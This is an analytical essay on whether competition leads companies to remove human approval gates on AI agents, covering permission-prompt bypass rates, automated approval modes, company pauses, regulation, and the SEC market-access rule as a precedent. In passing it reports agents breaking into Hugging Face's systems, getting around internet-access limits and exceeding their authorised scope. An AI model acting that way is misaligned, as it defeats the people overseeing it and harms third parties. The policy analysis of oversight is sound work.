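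The model contains no courts or regulators. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* proposed adding a regulator, and a comment there suggests that teams may need some safety just for their systems to work in the real world. A penalty is easy to add to the version in which nobody knows any team's capability. If the winner of a hostile race with a *μ* of 1 must pay a penalty as large as the prize for success when a disaster occurs, two teams choose complete safety, and five teams choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.2. The penalty has to be very large to have this effect, and someone must be able to collect it after the disaster.

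The percentages from this race are meaningless for businesses that sell or use agents, because many companies can succeed at once and a faulty migration does not end the contest for everyone. But the model is too optimistic about ordinary business in one respect. In the model, a winner that causes a disaster loses everything it hoped to gain, whereas a migration company may keep its profits while its clients' customers suffer most of the harm.

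### Convenience and competition

People also remove gates when they have no rival. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have bypassed or silenced permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start without them. These figures show that the prompts annoy people, but not that companies are racing each other. A hobbyist has the same reason to click "don't ask again" as an engineer whose company has competitors.

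By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version of Codex had written a standing permission for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Trębacz and colleagues also found a settings file among OpenAI's own staff that always allowed Codex to launch another Codex session with an option called "yolo".

Competition may still contribute, since an engineer with a deadline has more reason to resent a prompt, and a competitor may have caused the deadline. To separate the two causes, Anthropic would have to compare users whose employers face close competition with users whose employers do not, or check whether users bypass prompts much more often after a competitor speeds up. It has published neither analysis.

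TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* quotes a survey in which 57 per cent of IT leaders expected to remove humans from the loop within a year. This is weak evidence of a race, because the writer, an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks, does not name the survey or say why the leaders expected this. The leaders may also have meant to replace human gates with automated ones.

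The cause matters because friction and rivalry need different remedies. A company can fix friction on its own by using a gate that interrupts less. Gusto, the software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were driving its engineers to bypass permission checks. Since mid-May, auto mode's classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of Gusto's sessions. Those engineers are better protected than they would be with the checks off, and Gusto needed no law or agreement with competitors to make the change. Rivalry is harder to deal with, because a company under enough pressure will drop even a gate that barely hinders its work unless its rivals have to keep theirs.

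### What AI companies have decided

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that most other Claude apps on those plans would follow within a week. In auto mode, a program decides most of the agent's permission requests that used to go to a person.

Whether the change weakened protection depends on what each user did before. It removed a human check for users who read every prompt carefully, but would add an automated one for users who bypassed them all. Those who bypassed the prompts may gain little in practice, because Anthropic doesn't change a default that a user has pinned, and at most asks other users who chose their own default whether they want to switch.

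Competition may have influenced the decision, because OpenAI had offered Auto-review since April and Anthropic advertises the extra output of auto mode users. But Anthropic also claimed in the announcement that its gate resists attacks better than OpenAI's. Companies therefore compete on safety as well as speed, at least where someone has measured safety. A buyer can compare two published attack rates much more easily than two companies' records of lost marketing opt-outs.

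Most of the other well-known decisions of 2026 concern how companies train or release models:

| Decision | What it restricts or permits | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards (February) | Development of models | Looser |
| Anthropic makes auto mode the default (August and October) | An agent's actions | Automated gate replaces many human ones |
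| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training (disclosed in August) | Training | Stricter for some weeks |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models' training and use of tools (September) | Training and all actions with tools | Stricter |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Release | Stricter |

The February decision is the clearest example of the race argument. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model, a leader whose rivals know its capability similarly takes only as much care as its lead allows. But the pledge to pause covered model development, so dropping it did not remove any gate from Claude Code.

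Two recent pauses are evidence that competition may not wear the safeguards down. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Also in August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies gave up valuable time. Still, a pause of a few weeks delays a company much less than a gate that slows every task for years, and a company falls less far behind if its main rival is also pausing.

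The September decisions concern agents' actions more directly. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. A gate would have decided each action separately instead of stopping all tool use. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI dealt with a problem in how an agent acts by withholding the model. It could try to sell the same model later with stricter gates, and good gates would then be a way to reach the market sooner.

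### Incidents, liability and customers

The break-in at Hugging Face suggests how an incident can counteract competition. It was public, traceable to one company, and a threat to that company's reputation. The harm no longer looked rare or distant, so the company had a reason to slow down. A less visible failure has no such effect. If an agent's migration causes customers to receive newsletters they had refused, few of them will learn the cause, and competitors will learn nothing from it.

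Liability could make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed them. If most migration companies come to require approval before a live run, a company that skips it may have more trouble defending itself in court. In the two-company example, a court would have to raise the company's share of the damage from one third to more than two thirds to remove the incentive to skip approval.

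Liability will be hard to enforce where many people each lose a little. A customer who gets an unwanted email has almost nothing to gain by suing, and the retailer may not discover the cause until the evidence is gone. Liability works better for one large loss with a clear cause, such as a deleted database. Even then, the migration company may be too small to pay, or its contract may limit what the client can recover.

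Large customers can insist on gates before anything goes wrong. Anthropic at first left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers so that their administrators had time to review the change. Administrators can also set one default for the whole company or turn auto mode off. Garner Health used this control to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Buyers may therefore use their power to standardise automated approval rather than preserve human approval.

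A retailer hiring a migration company can require the engineer's approval in the contract and ask for the records. This protects the retailer if it can check the records, but the people whose marketing preferences are at stake are not parties to the contract. The retailer will demand enough protection for them only if it expects that harm to them will also harm the retailer.

### What current rules require

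President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It is the closest thing American developers have to a shared minimum standard. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, which commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The controls must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

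A company could meet that commitment with action-level gates, but it could also rely on training or on monitoring that raises an alarm after the action. The accord does not require approval before an irreversible action. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass their audits with very different safeguards.

The accord now has some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, they also committed to set minimum standards for internal controls and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance. But the accord is still voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set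 their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". If a company fell behind its rivals, it could weaken its controls, and the accord would not make that illegal.

Illinois has gone further with Senate Bill 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law's main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that these developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours, and from 2028 they must pay for an independent audit every year.

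None of these duties requires a gate on individual actions. Auditors check whether a developer follows its own stated protocols. Akerman, a law firm, compares the approach to securities law, which requires companies to disclose risks and leaves the public to judge them. If a developer's framework promises that a person will approve certain actions, an auditor can check whether that happens. Competitors could then trust the promise more, which would help with the problem of hidden gates. But a developer that promises less gives the auditor less to check, so the law may encourage vague commitments.

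The fines are small relative to developers' revenues. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* gives maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. In the race model, by comparison, the penalty that made two hostile teams fully safe was as large as the prize. Reputational damage from a published audit may deter developers more than the fines do.

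The law will probably affect AI development beyond Illinois. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that Illinois, California and New York, which have similar laws, make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market. A developer is unlikely to maintain one safety framework for those states and another for the rest of the country. But National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) explains that the main duties do not apply to ordinary businesses that use AI, although the law may change their vendor contracts, so the retailer can still remove its own gate before the live database.

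Congress may set a national minimum. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would originally have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, one of its sponsors released an outline that would keep more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by the end of that month. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring see interest in such federal legislation from both parties but consider its scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

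The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating how people supervise an AI system in operation. Under Article 14, providers must design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. A person does not normally have to approve every action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. With some exemptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

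These duties have not yet taken effect. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. A coding agent that migrates a retailer's customer database would not normally count as high-risk anyway. For most agents, then, developers and the companies that use the agents still decide whether to have gates.

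### How the SEC ended unchecked access to markets

US stock markets offer a precedent for requiring gates on fast automated actions. Only members and approved subscribers can send orders directly to a trading venue, so other traders reach it through a broker. By 2010 some brokers let customers send orders that carried the broker's identifier but didn't pass through the broker's systems. When nobody checked the orders before they reached the market, traders called this "naked" access.

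The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the final rule from the US markets regulator, explains why the practice was attractive. Customers could trade faster, pay less and keep their strategies confidential, while brokers could compete for more business. Some brokers relied only on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls of their own.

The brokers were already legally responsible for every order under their identifiers, yet some applied no checks, which is a reason not to rely on liability alone. As with the migration companies, they gained business immediately, while any losses might never come and could spread to other traders through the market.

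The SEC illustrated the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million, too many for a person to review one by one.

Rule 15c3-5 therefore requires brokers to use automated checks that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks and can no longer rely on a customer's word. It must also review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them. When the SEC proposed the rule, it said the checks would have to run before an order reached the market, which would effectively prohibit naked access.

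The rule also let a broker add checks without fear of losing customers to one that had none. The SEC wanted uniform standards partly so that traders could not shop around for weaker ones. It received 47 comment letters on its proposal, and nearly all commenters supported the overall goal. One would expect companies in a prisoner's dilemma to welcome a requirement that would put them at a disadvantage if they adopted it alone, although supporting a goal in a letter to a regulator commits them to little.

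Requiring gates did not ensure that they all worked. In August 2012, more than a year after brokers had to comply, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when a faulty program flooded the market with orders for about 45 minutes. In 2013, the SEC charged the firm with breaking this rule because its controls were inadequate, and Knight paid $12 million to settle.

A similar rule for AI agents would be harder to write. An order has a price and a size, so a program can compare it with a limit almost instantly. The danger of an agent's command may depend on what the user meant, and the automated gates that assess this still make many mistakes. A broker can also see a runaway program's losses within minutes, whereas the retailer may not notice for weeks that its marketing opt-outs are gone.

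Enforcement would also be harder than it is on US exchanges, where every order passes through a firm that the SEC can inspect and fine. Agents work through email, databases and cloud services in many countries, and a company can run an openly available model on its own computers with no gate. A rule for the largest developers would not cover that company, and a rule for every business that uses an agent would be very expensive to enforce.

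Payments come closest to the conditions that made the market-access rule practical. Most electronic payments pass through a bank or card company, and each has an amount and a recipient. A regulator could require these firms to hold any agent's payment above a limit the customer has set. Every business would face the same short delay, so none would lose customers by accepting it. But this rule would not help with the retailer's migration, because no bank handles the script and a preset limit would not reveal the missing opt-outs.
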